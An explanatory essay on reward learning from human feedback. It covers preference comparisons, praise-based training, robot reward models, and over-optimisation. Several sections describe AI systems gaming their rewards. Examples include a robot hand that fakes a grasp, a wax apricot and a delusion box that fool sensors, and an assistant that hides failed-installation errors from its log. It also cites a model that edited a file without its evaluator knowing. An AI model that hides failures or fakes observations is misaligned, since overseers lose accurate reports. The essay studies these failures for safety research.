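In the paper's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips. A reward for a backflip seems hard to write in terms of the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the robot practised using rewards from the current reward model, a person compared pairs of clips from that practice, and the program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could perform repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

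The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the outcome by watching the videos, so there is no success rate. They also used 800 comparisons to train a simulated two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, again in under an hour.

The team used eight standard simulated robotics tasks that already had reward functions and hid those functions from the robot. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot did almost as well on most tasks as one trained on the true reward, though the human labels were sometimes only half as efficient as labels from a program with access to the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the human comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each.

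Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The team put the cost of 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. People had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did. (They did, however, have to keep judging as the robot changed. Labels collected only at the start led to strange behaviour, one of the effects of training hard against a learned reward.)

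The program trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. The team called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The contractors' instructions included this sentence: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They were supposed to ignore how the robot had got there. In terms of the model, they were to judge the reward within the clip and leave out the robot's prospects afterwards. It is doubtful that people can do this. In Enduro, a racing game, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car as well as the passing itself. This helped the program to learn, as intermediate rewards can, but it means the labels measured something other than the points in the game.

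### What praise measures

The ambiguity is easiest to see when a person watches the robot live and presses a button to praise or blame a recent action. Suppose the gripper releases the apricot two centimetres above the plate. The apricot stays on the plate 70% of the time and otherwise rolls off and can't be recovered. The reward is 1 if it comes to rest on the plate, and discounting is negligible.

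The reward is 0 at the moment of release because nothing has landed yet. The value of letting go is 0.7. The advantage is the value of the action minus the value of the situation under the robot's usual behaviour. For a beginner that succeeds half the time from this position, letting go has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. For a practised robot that usually sets the apricot down gently and succeeds 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

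| What the person might be judging | Beginner | Practised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at this step | 0 | 0 |
| Value of letting go | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Advantage of letting go | +0.2 | −0.2 |

So a person who judges by advantage praises the beginner and scolds the practised robot for the same action in the same scene.

TAMER, an early system for learning from praise, uses the label roughly as the value of an action. Knox and Stone (2008) had people train the program to play Tetris by giving it positive or negative signals. It learned to predict the signal and always took the action with the highest prediction. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone.

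Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explain why TAMER does not add up future praise the way a robot would add up reward. An attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the praise includes the long-term consequences, and adding up praise would count them twice. It can also create loops. If a trainer praises the apricot robot for each move towards the plate but does not scold it for moving back, a robot that maximises total praise can go back and forth indefinitely. A later version did add up predicted praise. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it used a discount factor close to 1, while the original used 0.

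Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but had not tested it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, each person saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, take a safe detour, or take the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

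The first step of that third round was identical each time, but its median rating was 24 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −23.5 if it had already been taking the detour, and −18 if it had been taking the shortest path. Individual ratings varied widely, and this is a single step in a toy task, but the median changed sign, as one would expect if people judge by advantage.

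COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats the feedback as the advantage and uses it directly to change the policy. Praise makes the latest action more likely in that situation and blame makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the signal. People used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds from image features that the trainers could not see. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback really is the advantage.

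Under this reading, praise should fade as the robot learns, because an action no longer has an advantage once it is the robot's usual behaviour. The trainer can stop praising the action and the robot will keep doing it. A program designed for a fixed signal for each action can misinterpret the fading praise. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which this made TAMER unlearn something.

Praise also arrives late, about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. At ten commands a second, that delay spans two to eight commands, so the program has to guess which one the person meant. COACH subtracts a fixed delay, which the original team set to 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with just over one second, for a different task and different trainers.

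### When a stepping stone becomes the goal

People who choose between recordings face the same question as people who give praise. Two clips of the apricot robot may both end before anything reaches the plate, one with the gripper above the plate and the other with it near the floor. Most people will pick the first. If 80% do, the standard model must fit a difference of 1.39 between the rewards earned within the two clips, so it learns that holding the apricot over the plate is good in itself.

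Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to show how bad the result can be. In a version adapted to the apricot, the robot is waiting for a clean plate, holding an apricot over the plate, or finished. The rewards per step are 0 for waiting, −1 for holding and 20 for finishing. After each success, somebody takes the plate away, and a new one has a 1% chance of arriving at each step.

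A robot that does the job waits 100 steps on average, holds the apricot for one step and finishes in one more. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. A robot that holds the apricot for ever earns −1 a step, the lowest possible average. A learned reward might give holding +1, one twentieth of the reward for finishing, because holding looks promising to people. Doing the job would then earn 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while holding for ever would earn 1 a step, making the worst policy under the true reward the best under the learned one.

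If a new plate always arrived after one step, the same error would do no harm. The robot would score 21 every three steps by doing the job, or 7 a step, so it would keep finishing. Marklund and colleagues conclude that confusing reward with value is dangerous when the goal is rewarding but hard to reach often, and some intermediate state is promising, easy to revisit and unrewarding in itself.

They also prove that ordinary comparisons can produce this confusion. In their model, people choose between clips by adding the value of the last state to the rewards along the way, but the program learns as if people considered only the rewards. If people compare single moves, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward with unlimited data equals the value function plus a constant. In the apricot case, holding would score about 18.6 points above waiting, and finishing 19.8 above it.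 Because holding would score nearly as high as finishing, the robot would never let go. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

The proof covers a small artificial world, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real tasks. However, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* provides an example. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but a program that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

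Mistaking advantage for reward is less harmful in theory. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 over the best policy, and every other action has a negative one, so a robot maximizes its total advantage by taking the best action every time. But learned advantages are never exact. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) found that robots in a set of test environments did poorly when the learned function was only close to the true advantage. A small positive error can cause this if the robot can collect it repeatedly.

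A better model of people's choices may help. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a version of the comparison formula that adds the value of each clip's last state to the clip's total reward. The program learns the reward and the value together, so it can attribute a preference for a gripper above the plate to the value of that position and leave the position's reward at zero. Clips that pass through the position without ending there help separate reward from value, because only the last state contributes its value. This is still an assumption about how people choose, and it would not fit someone who ignored the future.

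A progress score raises the same problem, since a robot that holds the apricot over the plate is 80% of the way there. If it receives a reward of 0.8 at every step, 100 steps of holding earn 80. If it receives the change in progress instead, holding earns nothing after the first step, and with no discounting the total for an attempt is the final progress minus the initial progress. The person's label is the same in both cases, so whether the robot has any reason to finish depends on how the designer uses it.

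### Labels for real robots

Several recent systems apply these methods to physical robots. HIL-SERL (2024) learns a yes-or-no success detector from labelled camera images and uses its output as the reward. A person can also take over the arm to correct it. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its robot model π*0.6 (2025) using a function that estimates the distance to the goal. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this function as explicitly a value function, so there is no need to treat progress as a reward.

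Robometer is a reward model for many robots and tasks, trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Its developers added no new human labels and instead derived labels from the data they already had. In a recording of an expert doing the task, progress at frame t of T is t/T, so the halfway frame counts as 50%. This treats elapsed time as progress, so an expert who pauses gets credit for the pause. The recording's last frame counts as success. Some operators had left the camera running after finishing, so the developers checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

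Failed attempts have no such timetable, so Robometer learns from them by comparison. For the same instruction, an expert recording ranks above a failed one. A recording that matches the instruction ranks above a recording of another task. A video that runs forwards ranks above one the program has partly rewound, in which the apricot seems to leave the plate again. In the team's tests, which included new scenes at three institutions, Robometer ranked recordings 14% better on average than earlier models and was 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report success rates in experiments with real robots that were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

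RoboReward gives a whole attempt one mark from 1 to 5. Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so they offer few examples of failure to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting an apricot on a plate became a failed attempt to put it in a bowl. They also cut videos short, ending them before the apricot reached the plate. These altered episodes and the original recordings made up a training set of about 45,000 marked episodes. People checked the marks in a separate test set of 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot.

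On that test set, Lee and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models by how far, on average, their marks were from the correct ones. No model did well on every task. The two RoboReward models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In the team's simulations, the accuracy of a model's marks had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the robots trained on them, so a reward model's accuracy on recordings is a reasonable guide to how useful it will be in training.

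The labels for both systems depend indirectly on human judgement. Somebody controlled the arm, decided when the task was done and stopped recording, and the builders treated that decision as the success label. An operator who considered the task done with an apricot on the rim of the plate would have trained the network to treat that as success.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot with rewards from the larger of their two models, a network trained to replace human labellers. The robot succeeded more often than one trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, but less often than one trained with rewards directly from people. People can therefore label success well enough to train a useful robot on short tasks whose outcome is visible on camera.

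## When the recording does not settle whether the task was done

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

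The people who approved those clips may have overlooked a clue, such as the hand looking too large. Or the video may have contained no clue, because a hand in front of the object looked nearly the same as a hand around it. OpenAI doesn't say which it was, and the white lines would have helped either way. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy, because more careful labelling can prevent an oversight but can't supply information that the recording lacks.

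A recording settles whether the task was done if all the attempts that could have produced it succeeded, or if all of them failed. The recording of the apricot near the rim of the plate could have come from a success or a failure. Suppose 70% of the attempts that produce this recording end with the apricot on the plate and 30% with it on the table behind. The best a labeller can do is answer "success" every time and be wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of three such labellers is wrong just as often, because all three have the same evidence.

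Voting does help with oversights. If each of three labellers independently misses a visible failure 10% of the time, the majority misses it only 2.8% of the time. So when careful labellers all agree, a wrong label is unlikely to be due to an oversight, but someone still has to check the kitchen to find out whether the label is wrong.

A labeller can also have all the necessary information but lack the skill to use it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a person can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. The paper also cites more recent cases of misled evaluators. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted a checklist as complete. Wen and colleagues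 (2024) found that language models could lead people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. Better-qualified labellers with more time could have caught some of those errors, but they could not have recovered information missing from a recording.

### A wax apricot

Missing information can cause problems even if every label in the training data is correct, as in a toy problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, describes on Arbital. The E's are hidden facts about the world. The goal is E_1, which equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. The percept S is a camera frame that depends on the E's in a complicated way. A is the agent's action, and the reward R is a simple signal that depends on the E's and A. The E's at the next step depend on the current E's and A.

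Early in training, the agent can take only a limited range of actions. Some of the hidden facts never change in this phase, and the reward matches the goal exactly. Later the range widens, those facts start to vary, and the agent can get the reward more easily without achieving the goal.

For the apricot robot, imagine a wax apricot on a shelf just above the plate. Let E_2 be 1 when the wax apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise. Motor commands run from 0 to 1, and only a command above 0.5 makes the arm knock the shelf hard enough for the wax apricot to roll off and land on the plate. In the early phase, the controller keeps every command at or below 0.5, so the wax apricot stays on the shelf and E_2 is always 0. As before, a person presses the reward button when they see an apricot on the plate, but the wax apricot looks like a real one on video.

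No clip from the early phase contains a fake apricot, so every label is correct. Two reward functions fit these labels perfectly. One rewards a real apricot on the plate, and the other rewards anything that looks like one. Collecting more clips from the same phase, however many, would not help us choose between them.

Then the controller allows commands up to 1. Putting a real apricot on the plate takes five steps, and knocking down the fake takes one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the real apricot is worth 0.59 and the fake 0.90. The person presses the button for both, so a robot that discovers it can knock down the fake will learn to prefer doing that. A reward model trained on the early clips would lead to the same result if its only input is the final frame, since the final frames are identical.

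A reward model that takes the whole history as input could in principle do better, because the history includes the hard knock. But the early labels contain no information about hard knocks, so the model's score for one will depend on how it generalises. People who label new clips by their appearance will then train it to score the fake highly.

Arbital describes the toy problem as untested, so no one has shown that an agent would switch to the fake, though it is natural to expect this of an agent trained on this reward. The article also requires the agent to use its wider range of action to achieve the goal better, which rules out some easy solutions. If full-strength commands let the arm place a real apricot in three steps instead of five, it should take three. A robot that stops learning at the end of the early phase would leave the wax apricot alone, but it would also keep taking five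 steps to place a real one.

### Agents that score their own observations

A robot that receives its reward from a button can also take a shortcut by pressing the button itself. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes the observation-utility agent, which avoids this weakness because it has no reward channel to seize. Its designer gives it a utility function over histories. The agent predicts which histories each possible plan could lead to, scores them with that function, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. If there is still a button on the kitchen wall, pressing it produces a history in which the plate is empty, and the agent gives that history a low score.

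The design still leaves some shortcuts. Suppose the robot needs five steps to place a real apricot on the plate, two to reach the button, and three to hold a photograph of an apricot on a plate in front of the lens. The person with the button sees only the video. The observation-utility agent scores 1 when its frames show an apricot on the plate, and its discount factor is again 0.9.

| Plan | Value if the button gives the reward | Value if the agent scores its frames | Apricot on the plate? |
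|---|---|---|---|
| Place a real apricot | 0.59 | 0.59 | yes |
| Press the button | 0.81 | 0 | no |
| Hold up the photograph | 0.73 | 0.73 | no |

The agent that scores its own frames ignores the button and holds up the photograph.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme version of the photograph, which they call the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can replace any observation with another. At each step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program for altering the observations that come back. At first the program changes nothing. They analyse idealised agents that no computer could run, and assume that each has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

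One of these agents resembles Dewey's. It has a goal that it can achieve once, it judges success from its observations alone, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real task takes five steps, success is worth at most 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. If the box can produce the right observation in one step, using it is worth 1/2 times the probability that the box exists. So the agent will use the box once it thinks that probability is above 1/16. The agent then replaces the camera's output with the picture it wants and can no longer see the kitchen.

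An agent that maximises reward is a little more cautious, because it gives up ordinary rewards if it relies on a box that isn't there. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step without the box. By Ring and Orseau's argument, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is 67% if r̄ is 0.5. It only has to falsify the reward and can leave its other observations intact.

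An agent that aims to predict its observations also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. But a robot designed only to learn about the kitchen has no particular reason to put an apricot on a plate.

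A utility function can use motor commands as well as frames, so the designer could score any history in which the arm approaches the lens 0. This blocks the photograph trick, but only because the designer thought of it, and the wax apricot trick still works. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's alternative, a utility function defined on the agent's model of its environment, works only if that model is accurate.

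### A labeller who sees only part of what happened

Ordinary training on human choices can produce behaviour similar to falsifying observations, without any sophisticated planning. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a labeller compares two attempts after seeing only part of each. For each attempt, the labeller assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might lie behind the recording and uses these probabilities to calculate an average total reward. The labeller then chooses between the two estimates according to the standard comparison formula. The training program treats the choices as if the labeller had seen everything, so it learns the labeller's estimates instead of the true totals and favours the policy whose attempts look best.

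For any policy, averaged over its attempts,

apparent total = true total + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is the average amount by which the labeller rates attempts too highly, counting zero for any attempt not rated too highly. The underestimate is calculated the same way for ratings that are too low.

Suppose training produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the labeller. The trained policy then has a higher apparent total and a lower true total than the truly best policy. By the equation, it must have a higher overestimate, a lower underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises the overestimate and looks better as a result, and overjustification when a policy lowers the underestimate but does worse in reality. The trained policy must show at least one of the two. Neither definition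 refers to what the agent intends.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same recording, and that the labeller's belief may depend on the recording but not on the policy the robot is following. It also assumes that the labeller's choices fit the formula, that the program has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent total. Real people don't choose as consistently as the formula requires, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also concede that people do not assign probabilities to complete sequences of events.

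The problem depends heavily on what the labeller is assumed to believe. If the labeller knew the robot's exact policy and how the world works, and reasoned perfectly, the estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear, even if the labeller saw nothing. But a robot's policy changes throughout training, and the labeller can only guess what it is.

In their main example, an AI assistant is asked to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics cards. The labeller sees only the log. The assistant gets 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one. The user dislikes hidden failures, so the assistant loses 1 more point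 for those.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When only the drivers appear in the log, the labeller thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there, for a total of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. The labeller therefore estimates the total as −2. If the assistant always hides errors, its true average is halfway between 11 and −5, which is 3, but its apparent average is halfway between 11 and −2, which is 4.5.

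| Policy | True average | Labeller's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors over the better policy that logs them, even if the labeller reads every line of the log with full attention.

A more suspicious labeller would prevent this. If the labeller believes that 5 out of 6 logs listing only the drivers come from runs with a hidden failure, the estimate for such a log drops to −4, the same as for a visible failure. Above that level of suspicion (about 83%), hiding a failure no longer raises the estimate, and training selects the best policy.

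But when success is unlikely, strong suspicion makes training favour the wrong policy. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers and earn 1, since an open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5. But stopping always leaves the log that looks suspicious, and a labeller who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure estimates its value at −4.4. Training then favours the open attempt, which will probably fail but leaves its errors visible. If the labeller's suspicion were below 83%, training would favour hiding errors again. When the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to the best policy, because hiding errors always looks better to the labeller than stopping. It leads either to a visible success or to the same log as stopping.

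In another of their examples, the assistant accepts a less valuable result to make its success visible. It installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the default log records only errors. Success is worth 6 with the default log and 5 with a detailed log, because the user does not want to read the extra detail. A failure is worth 0, and stopping after Python is worth 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, the default log averages 3 and the detailed log 2.5. But a labeller who sees no errors can't tell whether the assistant installed NumPy or stopped after Python. If the labeller thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, they will estimate the default log at 0.75 and the detailed log at 2.5. Training then favours the detailed log, even though it is worth half a point less on average. The apricot robot might similarly learn to turn every apricot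 in front of the camera for several seconds before setting it down.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on these examples, using a program in place of a human labeller. In the hidden-error example, the learned behaviour changed at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. This supports the mathematics but doesn't measure how suspicious real people are. If the training program were given the labeller's beliefs, it could correct for some of these errors. Lang and Forré develop this approach.

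### More sensors

Many of these failures can be fixed simply by recording more. A second camera behind the plate would show an apricot on the table. An unedited log would show the error. For the robot hand, a few white lines were enough. Lang and colleagues hope developers will make sure their evaluators can observe everything relevant.

An extra sensor helps if its readings differ between success and failure and the robot can't fake the right reading in fewer steps than the task takes. Suppose the designer keeps the camera and brings back the kitchen scale, which must read between 35 and 60 grams. The wax apricot weighs 15 grams, so it no longer earns the reward by itself. The robot could still fake both readings by placing a pebble on the plate where the wax apricot hides it from the camera, but that would take eight steps in all and be worth 0.43. A real apricot is worth 0.59, so the robot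 does better with a real one.

The robot can still fake the task, and the scale works only because the fake takes too many steps. If the robot later learns to place the pebble and the wax apricot in four steps, the fake is worth 0.66 and becomes the better choice again. The designer may never have to worry about this with an arm bolted to a table, with cameras out of its reach and few objects around it. A robot with more strength, more tools or a better understanding of its sensors will find more ways to fake the task in fewer steps.

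Occasional inspections can replace some of the sensors. Suppose a person goes into the kitchen after randomly chosen attempts and picks up the fruit. In the original setup, the fake took one step and is worth 0.90 if nobody checks. If a caught fake gets no reward, the person has to check at least 35% of attempts to make the real apricot the better choice. If a caught fake gets a penalty of 10, checking 4% is enough. The robot must not be able to predict which attempts the person will check, or it will use the fake only on the others.

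Lang and colleagues mention research on combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent does the checking itself. It never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, which may require substantial resources.

Extra recordings also take time to watch. Four cameras turn a ten-second attempt into 40 seconds of video, and the full log of a long software task can run to thousands of lines. A labeller who has to skim will miss things, possibly including the evidence the extra sensors were added to capture. People might instead ask the machine what the camera missed, but they would need a reliable way to get a true answer.

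More fundamentally, every sensor is part of the world the robot acts on. Arbital points out that a sufficiently advanced AI could put a television screen in front of any of its sensors. It could also take control of the reward button, or change the connection between the button and the signal the program receives. The designer might add a signal, Q, that indicates whether anything has interfered with the reward, but Q works only until the agent becomes able to interfere with Q too. A sensor added to guard Q would have the same weakness.

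Yudkowsky suggests using Q only in the early stages of training. The designer would repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time adding a new and easier way to get the reward without an apricot. During the first few widenings, Q would flag any fake method the agent used. The designer would then switch Q off, continue widening the range, and see whether the agent still avoided new kinds of fake while getting better at placing real apricots. Yudkowsky thinks this is closer to something people could try with ordinary machine-learning tools than identifying the hidden cause behind the sense data and making that the goal.

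Yudkowsky also doubts that success would prove much. The agent might have learned only to avoid interfering with its own reward signal, without coming to care about apricots. If someone else walked into the kitchen and started interfering with the button, he would be less confident that this agent would keep putting apricots on the plate.

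## What optimisation does to the errors in a labelled function

Suppose the camera shows everything that matters, and a reward model trained on human labels correctly scores 99% of the apricot robot's recordings. In the other 1%, the robot puts a peach on the plate and the model scores it as a success. This model is excellent for sorting old recordings but may be a poor target for training, because the robot gets the same reward for a peach as for an apricot. If the peaches are easier to reach, the robot will learn to pick them up, and an error that affected 1% of the old recordings will affect most of the new ones.

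Accuracy is averaged over one set of recordings, and training replaces that set with another. The harm an error does therefore depends both on how common it is at the start and on how the mistaken score compares with the scores of everything else the robot does.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

Designers often add a penalty for departing from the initial policy, the one the robot had before it began to train on the reward. Training then maximises

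average score − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the attempts the trained policy makes, where p is an attempt's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the initial one. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. β sets how heavily training penalises KL, so a small β means strong optimisation.

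The best policy under this rule has a simple form. Moving a little probability from one outcome to another changes the average score by the difference between their scores. It changes the penalty by β times the difference between their values of ln(new probability / old probability). At the optimum no such move helps, so score − β ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every outcome. Rearranging gives

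new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, the untrained robot puts an apricot on the plate in 17% of attempts, puts a peach there in 14%, and fails in some other way in 69%, usually by dropping the fruit. A correct function would score these outcomes 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the first two percentages by e^1.6, or 4.95, and the third by e^0.4, or 1.49. This gives 84.2, 69.3 and 102.9. Dividing each by their sum gives the rates after optimisation, which are 33% for the apricot, 27% for the peach and 40% for other failures.

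| Outcome | Before training | After, scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 | After, scored 1, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot on the plate | 17% | 33% | 60% |
| Peach on the plate | 14% | 27% | 7% |
| Other failure | 69% | 40% | 33% |

Successes have almost doubled with the flawed function, which will please someone who tracks only the success rate, but peaches have almost doubled too. When β is large, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.39 here. Peaches can therefore become more frequent even if they score lower than apricots, as long as they outscore dropped fruit, which makes up most of the untrained robot's attempts.

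If the flawed function scores the peach slightly higher than the apricot, at 0.9, stronger optimisation eventually destroys the success it first produced.

| β | Apricot | Peach | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% | under 1% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | under 1% |

This rise and fall is called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models. A large reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of people, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. During training against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When the program instead picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the curve d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Here d is the square root of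 KL, and a and b are fitted constants. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because training ended sooner on the same curve but did not reach a better one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Suppose a score is the true value plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An attempt that scores 2 points above average then has a true value that is, on average, 1 point above average. With this kind of error, selecting for the score gives half the apparent gain but never does harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have come from a different kind of error, such as a peach being consistently overrated.

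More labels allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41%. The paper recommends increasing K in step with ln M, because a policy that moves further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Its experiments also used text, with a large reward model in place of people.

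### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots whose success rate rose while they also learned to act on the wrong object. A user watching only for a drop in the success rate would not have noticed the problem.

In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, the team counted a wrong-object failure. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then took 5,040 attempts. The reward was the probability of success at the last of eight frames, as estimated by Robometer, the reward model trained on a million recordings. A control group of runs instead received the true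 degree of completion, which the simulator calculated from the middle drawer's position.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are about four points, so the control's 1.6-point rise could be due to chance. Every run with Robometer or RoboReward increased wrong-object failures. Because the control used the same task, initial policy and training method, the difference must come from the reward.

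The team repeated the experiment with a different initial policy and cabinet layout and found a smaller effect. They compared the same test attempts before and after training. Of the attempts that had originally failed in some way other than a wrong-object failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 arm facing a cabinet built to match the simulated one. In 120 trials per group, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and those trained on true completion 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but with so few trials the margin of error on those gains is about nine points.

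### Why accuracy hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's figure was 0.850, which most users would consider good. When the only failures included were wrong-object failures, the figure was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

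The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer's figure against those other failures was 0.914. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, so the overall figure was

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

There were so many easy cases that the overall figure would have been about 0.76 even if the figure against the wrong drawer had been 0. But training doesn't weight failures in this way. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-object failures and 0.32 to all attempts together, so under the reweighting formula successes and wrong-object failures should both become more common.

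Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave an average score of 0.75 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.60 to attempts that opened the top one. Robometer, like RoboReward, had learned to recognise when a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

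### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so it can predict the effects of training. Luo and colleagues applied it after training in the drawer task with Robometer. Given how much the average score had risen, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Under some other rewards, the formula got the size of the changes badly wrong. For example, it predicted a 27.7-point increase in success when the actual increase was 15.5 points. The formula can only reweight behaviour that the initial policy already shows, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

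In a second, stricter test, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mainly took the place of a right one. A wrong stack's score should therefore be compared with a right stack's score rather than with the overall average. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from the second of two positions, whichever cube it was.

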